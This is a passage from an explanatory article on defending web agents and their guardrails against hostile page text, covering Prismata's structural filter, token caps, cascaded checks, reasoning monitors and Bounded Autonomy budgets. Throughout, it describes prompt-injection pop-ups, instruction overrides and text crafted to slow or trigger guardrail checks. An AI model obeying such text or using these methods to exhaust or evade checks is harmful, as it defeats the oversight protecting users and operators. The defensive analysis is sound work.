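### Stopping the wrong agent

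Neither AutoGuard nor a context bomb checks whose agent is reading. Lee and Park tested the effect of AutoGuard's text by adding it to the websites in WebArena, where agents do everyday tasks such as shopping. GPT-4o completed 4.4% of the tasks, compared with a published baseline of 13.1%. The baseline came from other researchers, whose software may have differed. But when Lee and Park reworded the text to spare legitimate agents, they found no significant loss, which suggests that the original wording caused most of the drop.

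The milder wording also stopped fewer hostile agents. Refusal rates fell by more than 10% for GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lee and Park see an inherent conflict between stopping hostile agents and letting legitimate ones work, and argue that the first should take priority. That would be a poor choice for a shop. Suppose 990 agents come to buy something for customers in a month and 10 come to steal data. If the original text affected them as it did in the experiments, it would prevent about seven thefts and lose the shop about 660 purchases.

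The trade-off is different on a page that customers rarely need, such as a directory of members, and Lee and Park recommend limiting the text to sensitive pages. Tracebit also relies on where it places its decoy password. An intruder tends to read every password stored in an account, whereas an agent repairing a fault usually needs a particular one and doesn't open the decoy. This protects narrow tasks better than broad ones, because a company's own agent reviewing all its passwords for a security audit would read the decoy too.

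Tracebit's method shows that its texts can disrupt ordinary work. The company first screened them on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated account, and kept the texts that stopped the agents. It suggests that customers choose texts aimed at models they don't use, but that works only until a customer changes models or a contractor brings a different one.

On the open web, people other than the site's owner can often add text to a page. A competitor could post a review that makes customers' agents give up on buying a coffee filter, and the shop might never find out why its sales had fallen. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models have no built-in separation between data and instructions.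 Site owners can also use this weakness to stop thieves' agents, so a developer who teaches an agent to ignore text from strangers will also make it ignore the owner's text.

Lee and Park gave the hostile agents a second model that removed suspicious text from each page before the agent read it. The agents' success rate returned to 79% for data collection and 84% for comment writing, but the delay was 3.1 times as long and each page cost 32% more. Operators of legitimate agents could use the same protection, with a similar delay and added cost.

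A defence that takes part in a conversation can be more selective than text on a page. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes TokenTrap, which answers suspected scam systems with harmless requests that take a lot of computation to process. It stops if the other side may be legitimate, if the evidence of a scam is weak, or if the other side keeps refusing. It also limits tokens, rounds and time.

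These limits greatly reduce what the defence can achieve. The paper reports that token use rose by factors of 568 to 2,487 over 50-round conversations, but the test of the limits allowed only five rounds and 4,000 tokens. One of the longer conversations used about 16,700 tokens per round, so the token limit would have ended it after the first round.

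## Defences and what each one limits

An agent's operator can remove hostile text before the guardrail reads it, have the guardrail write less, stop a check that runs too long, or keep a long check from delaying anyone else. Each limits a different part of the damage. Most published defences target other attacks, so how well they work against text that slows a guardrail often has to be inferred.

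### Filtering a page by its structure

A standard prompt-injection classifier rated the hostile texts in the guardrail study as less than 0.1% likely to be injections, so it would have let them through. Limiting page length wouldn't help much either, because such a text can be no longer than a long customer review.

Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, describe a filter based on where text sits on a page rather than how suspicious it sounds. It uses the page's DOM tree, in which a single chain of elements leads from the root to any given button. Villa and Tan call this chain the button's critical path. For the button that adds the coffee filter to the basket, the path might run through the main part of the page, the product panel and the order form. The reviews are on another branch.

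Prismata gives a language model the user's task and the path to one button in the page's tree, and the model judges whether the task needs that button. A hostile review on another branch of the tree can't influence the answer, because it isn't included in the model's input.

Some paths contain a stranger's text, such as the path to a reply button inside a review. Prismata therefore also works down each path from the root, one level at a time, and labels every element by its origin: the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It fixes each label before it reveals the next level. If a heading or a name in the code shows that reviews follow, Prismata labels everything below it "user". An element can't be trusted more than the element above it. Villa and Tan adapted this rule from the 1977 Biba model, which protects trusted data from less trusted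 data.

Another model receives only the task and identifies which origins the task requires. Ordinary software then removes content from other origins from the description the agent receives, makes the remaining text from strangers read-only, and rejects any click on a disabled element. If the two labelling methods give an element different labels, the stricter label applies.

The weak point is untrusted text that lies on the path to a button with no warning before it. To find out how common this is, Villa and Tan used language models to label 5,664 pages. They found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, of which 1,086 contained something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 of those cases, nothing in the page's structure signalled the untrusted text beforehand. Of these, 79 involved ordinary links and 15 involved buttons or form fields, which is 0.017% of all the untrusted content found.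 Because models produced the labels, a count this small could be far from the true number.

The main tests used WebArena, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, and three kinds of hostile pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

| Content of the pop-up | Attack success, without → with Prismata | Tasks completed, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| No pop-up | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
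| A supposed shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| A false claim that the task is complete | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| An attempt to override the agent's instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |

Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. In a smaller test with attacks adapted to Prismata, success rates of 65% to 100% fell to zero.

On clean sites, the agent failed about one in nine of the tasks it would have completed without Prismata, probably because Prismata hid elements it needed. Villa and Tan compared several labelling models with a human expert on 20 pages. GPT-5.4-nano was the best at removing content the expert would have rejected, but it also removed 17% of the content the expert would have kept.

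Prismata is also slow. Over 20 tasks, the combined running time of all model requests rose from 1,650 seconds to 4,128. Many of these requests run in parallel, so users would wait less than these totals. The cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and it would have been $2.92 higher if the software hadn't reused earlier work on similar pages.

None of the tests involved slowing a guardrail. Prismata's filter should still help if the guardrail receives the filtered page, because a removed review can't lengthen the check. A review labelled read-only can still lengthen it, because the label restricts what the agent may click, not what the guardrail has to read. Reviews also stay on the page when the user's request depends on them, such as a request for the best-reviewed coffee filter.

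Villa and Tan also assume that the site is honest. A hostile shop's own product description would count as the developer's text and stay on the page. In the survey of live websites, site operators were responsible for most of the embedded instructions. Prismata itself could also be attacked, because its labelling models read parts of the page. Each model receives only one path and picks from a fixed set of answers, which should limit an attack's effect unless the model reasons at length before it picks.

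### Checks that write little or nothing

Hostile text can do little to lengthen the answers of a guardrail trained to be brief, as the desktop test suggested for one small model. Brief answers needn't be less accurate, at least when the guardrail has a narrow job. Uber's guardrail compares requests with short descriptions of what an agent should and shouldn't do. Pal and colleagues report that it wrongly approved 4.7% of the cases it should have blocked, compared with 25% for a generic guardrail built on a language model. It also recognised 93.5% of requests outside the agent's job, up from 57.3%. One of the designs they investigated compares a request with stored examples by numerical similarity, so it generates no text. But their figures come from conversations with users, and checking whether a payment matches a long shopping session is a harder problem.

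A score read from a model's internal states also needs no written answer. Khatri and colleagues take the 4,096 numbers that Llama 3.1 8B has computed by the last token of its input, and feed them to a network with 12.6 million parameters, or 0.16% of the larger model's size. They compare the delay with that of a conventional arrangement, in which separate models check the prompt and the response:

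L_guard = T_prompt + T_model + T_response + 2T_network

L_score = max(T_model, T_score)

The terms in the first formula are added because each step waits for the previous one. In the second, the small network runs alongside the main model. The network took under a millisecond, while the model typically needed 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its response, so the scoring added practically no delay. The network does the same number of calculations whatever the page contains, so hostile text can lengthen the check only by giving the main model more to read.

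It may still change the score. The study's highest F1 score, 99%, comes from a data set that also contains disguised harmful requests, but Khatri and colleagues used only the undisguised part. On each of the other two sets, the network missed 18.6% of the harmful examples. Khatri and colleagues argue that an outside attacker can't easily counter the method without seeing the internal states. This protection is weak for an open model such as Llama, because anyone can download it and test text on their own copy. They leave tests against such an attacker to future work. An operator who rents a closed model usually can't use the method at all, because the provider doesn't expose the internal states.

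### Forcing the slower check

Many operators will want written reasoning for difficult cases, so a natural compromise is a quick check that calls a slower one only when needed. Let t₁ and t₂ be the running times of the quick and slow checks, and r the share of actions that go on to the slow one. The average time per action is

T = t₁ + r × t₂

Anthropic's guardrail works this way, and its first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in the company's test. If the quick check takes half a second and the slow one three seconds, the average is about 0.8 seconds per action. A hostile page that makes the slow check take 27.6 times as long, which was the average slowdown in the web-shop test, raises that average to 7.5 seconds if r stays at 8.5%. If the page also makes the quick check flag every action, the quick check no longer saves any time and the average rises to 83 seconds.

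Whether a page can force the slower check therefore depends on what triggers it. In Anthropic's design, the trigger is a "block" from the first stage, so the page has to cause a false alarm. This seems feasible, because in the OpenHands test, text written to prolong the model's reasoning also led it to rate harmless actions as risky. However, that model was reasoning at length when it gave its ratings, and a single-token filter might respond differently. No published test measures how often slowing text causes a quick first stage to trigger a slow second one.

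An operator can make r harder to influence. If the quick check receives the user's request and the proposed action but no page text, a review can affect it only through the action itself, for example by persuading the agent to enter a different address. Claude Code removes tool results from the check requests that it sends itself, which has a similar effect. The operator can also decide in advance which actions get the slow check, for example every payment but never opening a page. The page then can't add slow checks without changing what the agent does. However, a quick check that never sees the page will miss some dangers visible only there.

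### Stopping a check that runs too long

A cap on the number of tokens a guardrail can write limits its running time. At 100 tokens a second, a cap of 1,200 tokens stops a check after 12 seconds of writing. If a normal analysis is 300 tokens long, hostile text can make it at most four times as long.

A cap reduces the work done in a computationally heavy stage only if it applies before that stage. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering such a stage, from emission caps, which limit only the results leaving it. For example, an object detector in a driverless car proposes many boxes that might contain a car or a pedestrian, then compares them to discard duplicates. In common designs the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so 1,000 boxes need up to about 500,000 comparisons and 10,000 boxes up to about 50 million. An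 emission cap of 100 boxes applies after the comparisons, so it prevents none of them. If the detector proposes 10,000 boxes, an admission cap of 1,000 avoids most of the comparisons.

To limit a guardrail's work, a cap must count every token its model generates, including hidden ones, and generation must stop when the count reaches the cap. Limiting only the length of the visible answer does nothing about a long hidden analysis that the model has already written. A timeout also fails to limit the work if the agent's software stops waiting while the server keeps generating.

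A low cap also cuts off some legitimate analyses. Gu and colleagues warn that budgets of this kind reduce usefulness and fairness. For example, if an operator sets the cap based on simple purchases, users making complicated ones will be left without a verdict more often. Any capped check may end before it reaches a verdict, in which case the fallback rule determines the outcome. The operator can reduce this problem by having the guardrail give a provisional verdict before its analysis, though that verdict will be less reliable than one reached afterward.

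Software can stop some checks earlier by watching for repetition, but in the guardrail study several models wrote far more than normal without looping.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, use one language model to monitor another's reasoning as it is written. The monitor reads each step and interrupts the reasoning when a step shows one of nine kinds of error, including loops, drift away from the question, and faulty logic. To check that all nine occur in practice, the researchers annotated 4,155 chains of reasoning, some from ordinary problem solving and some from attacks that prolonged or misdirected the reasoning.

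In a test on 450 reasoning chains, the best version of the monitor found the exact position of the error 87.11% of the time, over 19% better than the best competing method that scores reasoning steps. It raised almost no false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, which is plausible because the main model keeps running while the monitor checks its output. The operator still pays to run a second model on all of that output.

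The monitor would probably catch a guardrail that clearly drifted into solving an unrelated puzzle. Text that imitates a safety assessment is harder to catch, because each step of the resulting analysis looks like part of the guardrail's job. The monitor would have to recognise that the analysis is too long for the action. The study's definition of safe reasoning requires a length that suits the difficulty of the question, but it gives no number, and a model may be a poor judge of how much analysis a payment needs. The researchers report that the monitor resists attempts to evade it, but those attempts did not involve an agent's guardrail. If the monitor also receives the page to judge what is relevant, hostile text can reach it too.

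### A budget that retries cannot renew

Capping the computation in each check doesn't limit the number of checks. An agent that keeps proposing actions can trigger one capped check after another, and software that retries after each failure multiplies them. Conventional rate limits don't solve this because they count requests or bytes. A single page of ordinary size can cause a large amount of computation, so a budget has to count tokens or seconds.

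*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task. Trusted software, called the Host, divides the task into a fixed plan of subtasks. The agent can decide how to carry out a subtask but can't add new ones. Each subtask gets one token allowance, based on how many tokens similar work has used. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew the allowance.

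All model and tool calls go through a gateway, which reserves tokens before it sends a request. Suppose that a check of the coffee-filter payment has an input of 10,000 tokens and may write up to 1,200. The gateway reserves 11,200 tokens. If the guardrail writes only 300, the gateway puts 900 back. If fewer than 11,200 tokens remain in the account, it doesn't send the request. In simplified form, the accounts always satisfy

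H = S + P + A

Here H is the total token budget, S is the tokens used, P is the tokens reserved for requests in progress, and A is the tokens still available. Because P and A can't be negative, S can't exceed H.

The Host also sets aside a fixed part of H for recovery. All interruptions during a task draw on this pool, and the number of recovery attempts is limited. Without these rules, an attacker could cause interruptions to get the agent more tokens to waste. Each attempt starts from a new input, which the Host rebuilds from confirmed facts without the content it has withheld. Rebuilding the input could also make retries more useful for a guardrail. Repeating a slow check on the same page is usually pointless, but a second check without the page text has a good chance of finishing. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues tested recovery only for the agent's own subtasks.

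The tests used τ²-bench, which simulates tasks in areas such as airline bookings, retail and telecom support. They compared the full system with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, the two performed about equally well. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of the tasks, and the full system used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full system completed 86% of the tasks, compared with 83% for the agent without budgets, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. The following results are for Qwen under the strongest version of each attack.

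| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | With budgets | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 percentage points |
| Misleading text added to several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Repeated error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The agent without budgets used 179,400 tokens when there was no attack, so the system removed most of the extra tokens caused by oversized results but less than a third of those caused by repeated errors. The 14-point loss in the second row occurs because work stops when the allowance runs out. Across all strengths of the three attacks, the system completed between 55% and 64% of the tasks with recovery and between 21% and 31% without it.

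Spending is guaranteed never to exceed H only if nobody tampers with the Host or bypasses the gateway, and the model provider counts input tokens correctly and enforces the output limit. The Host must also be able to check progress in a trusted record, such as the shop's order database. A company that runs an agent on its own systems can arrange this, but someone sending an agent to unfamiliar shops usually can't. The token limit would still work there, because it needs only the gateway and correct counts, but the Host couldn't independently verify that a subtask was complete.

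The budget covers every model call, so a guardrail's checks would count towards it. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attack on a guardrail, but with a single shared budget, a slow check would use up tokens that the agent needs to finish the purchase. A separate budget for the guardrail avoids that, and it also stops a wasteful agent from using up the tokens needed to check the payment. Neither arrangement guarantees that the user gets the coffee filter, because a budget only limits how many tokens an attack can use.

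### Separate queues and cancelled work

Bounded Autonomy sets budgets for individual tasks and doesn't cover the case where users share a guardrail. The remedies below are standard in other computing services, but their effect on guardrails under attack is inferred.

Quotas stop one agent from taking over a server. If the server can run 16 checks at once and each agent may run two, an agent with a hostile review in its history can use at most an eighth of the capacity. Quotas don't prevent overload when a hostile page is popular, because eight agents that open it at about the same time can use all the capacity without exceeding their quotas.

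Separate queues handle this case better. The operator could reserve 12 of the 16 places for checks that have run for less than five seconds and move longer ones to the other four. Long checks would then mostly delay other long checks. However, the operator pays for capacity that is often idle, and honest users whose analysis takes long may have to wait for one of the four places. Separate queues are most useful when the guardrail is small or nearly full.

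A timeout doesn't by itself stop the server's work. If the agent's software gives up after 30 seconds on a check that would take 12 minutes, the server may keep working on it for another 11 and a half minutes. If the software retries twice, three copies of the same check can be running at once. The software therefore needs to signal the server to cancel the check when it times out, and retry only after the old attempt has ended.

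Since one page can affect many agents, an operator could also count the long checks each web address causes and, after several, stop passing that page's text to the guardrail. A competitor could trigger this rule by posting a review that causes long checks on a shop's page, and the guardrail would then no longer see the shop's own product description. Removing only the text posted by strangers, as Prismata does, would be less damaging.

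### A design for the coffee filter

A shopping agent can combine these measures. Before the agent reads a page, software removes advertisements and, unless the user has asked about them, reviews. Fixed rules limit the price to €20 and allow delivery only to the address the user supplied. A quick check without page text covers all 12 actions and takes half a second for each. The payment also always gets a slower check with written reasoning, as does any other action the quick check flags. The slower check includes the remaining page text because it has to assess whether the filter being bought fits the machine.

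A cap of 1,200 tokens limits each slower check to about 12 seconds. The number of slower checks also needs a limit, but many ordinary purchases would exceed a strict one. If the quick check is as prone to false alarms as Anthropic's first stage and the alarms are independent, it will flag about one of the 11 actions besides payment in an average purchase. A limit of one slower check for these actions would be too low for 24% of ordinary purchases, compared with about 1% for a limit of three. The design therefore allows three and reserves a fourth for the payment, so that a hostile page can't use them all before checkout.

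If the payment check reaches its cap, the software repeats it once without page text and then asks the user. For steps that are easy to undo, such as filling the basket, the agent can continue.

In an ordinary purchase, the checks take about 12 seconds, compared with 36 seconds if every action gets a three-second analysis. Under attack, they take at most about 66 seconds, made up of 6 seconds for the quick checks and 12 for each of five slower ones, including the repeat. Without the limits, 12 checks at 27.6 times their normal length would take almost 17 minutes. These totals exclude reading input and waiting in a queue.

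The guardrail's token budget can be set just as precisely. If a check reads 2,000 tokens without the page text and 10,000 with it, about 72,000 tokens cover the worst case. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, they cost just under 10 cents.

The arithmetic is only as good as its parts, and most of them lack a direct test.

| Part of the design | What it limits | Evidence from text that slows guardrails |
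|---|---|---|
| Filter based on page structure | Text from strangers that reaches the guardrail | None. The main tests used pop-ups aimed at the agent |
| Quick first check | Length of most checks | Indirect. One guardrail trained to be brief kept its answers short |
| Limit on slower checks | Number of long checks | None |
| Token cap or timeout | Length of each slower check | Direct. Long checks ended, but often without a verdict |
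| Repeat without page text | Missing verdicts | None |
| Token account per purchase | Total cost | None. The tests used attacks on the agent |
| Separate queues and cancellation | Delay to other users | None. The test with a shared guardrail measured only the delay |

The time limit is the most dependable part because it depends on the caps, not on how well a model resists the page. The filter and the quick check are less certain, and their failures would lead to extra questions for the user or a wrong purchase. A dishonest seller could still advertise the wrong filter as compatible, and every check could finish on time and approve it. The caps also apply only to the guardrail. A page that makes the agent itself reason for ten minutes between two quick checks would stay within all of them, so the agent needs its own token account and deadline.
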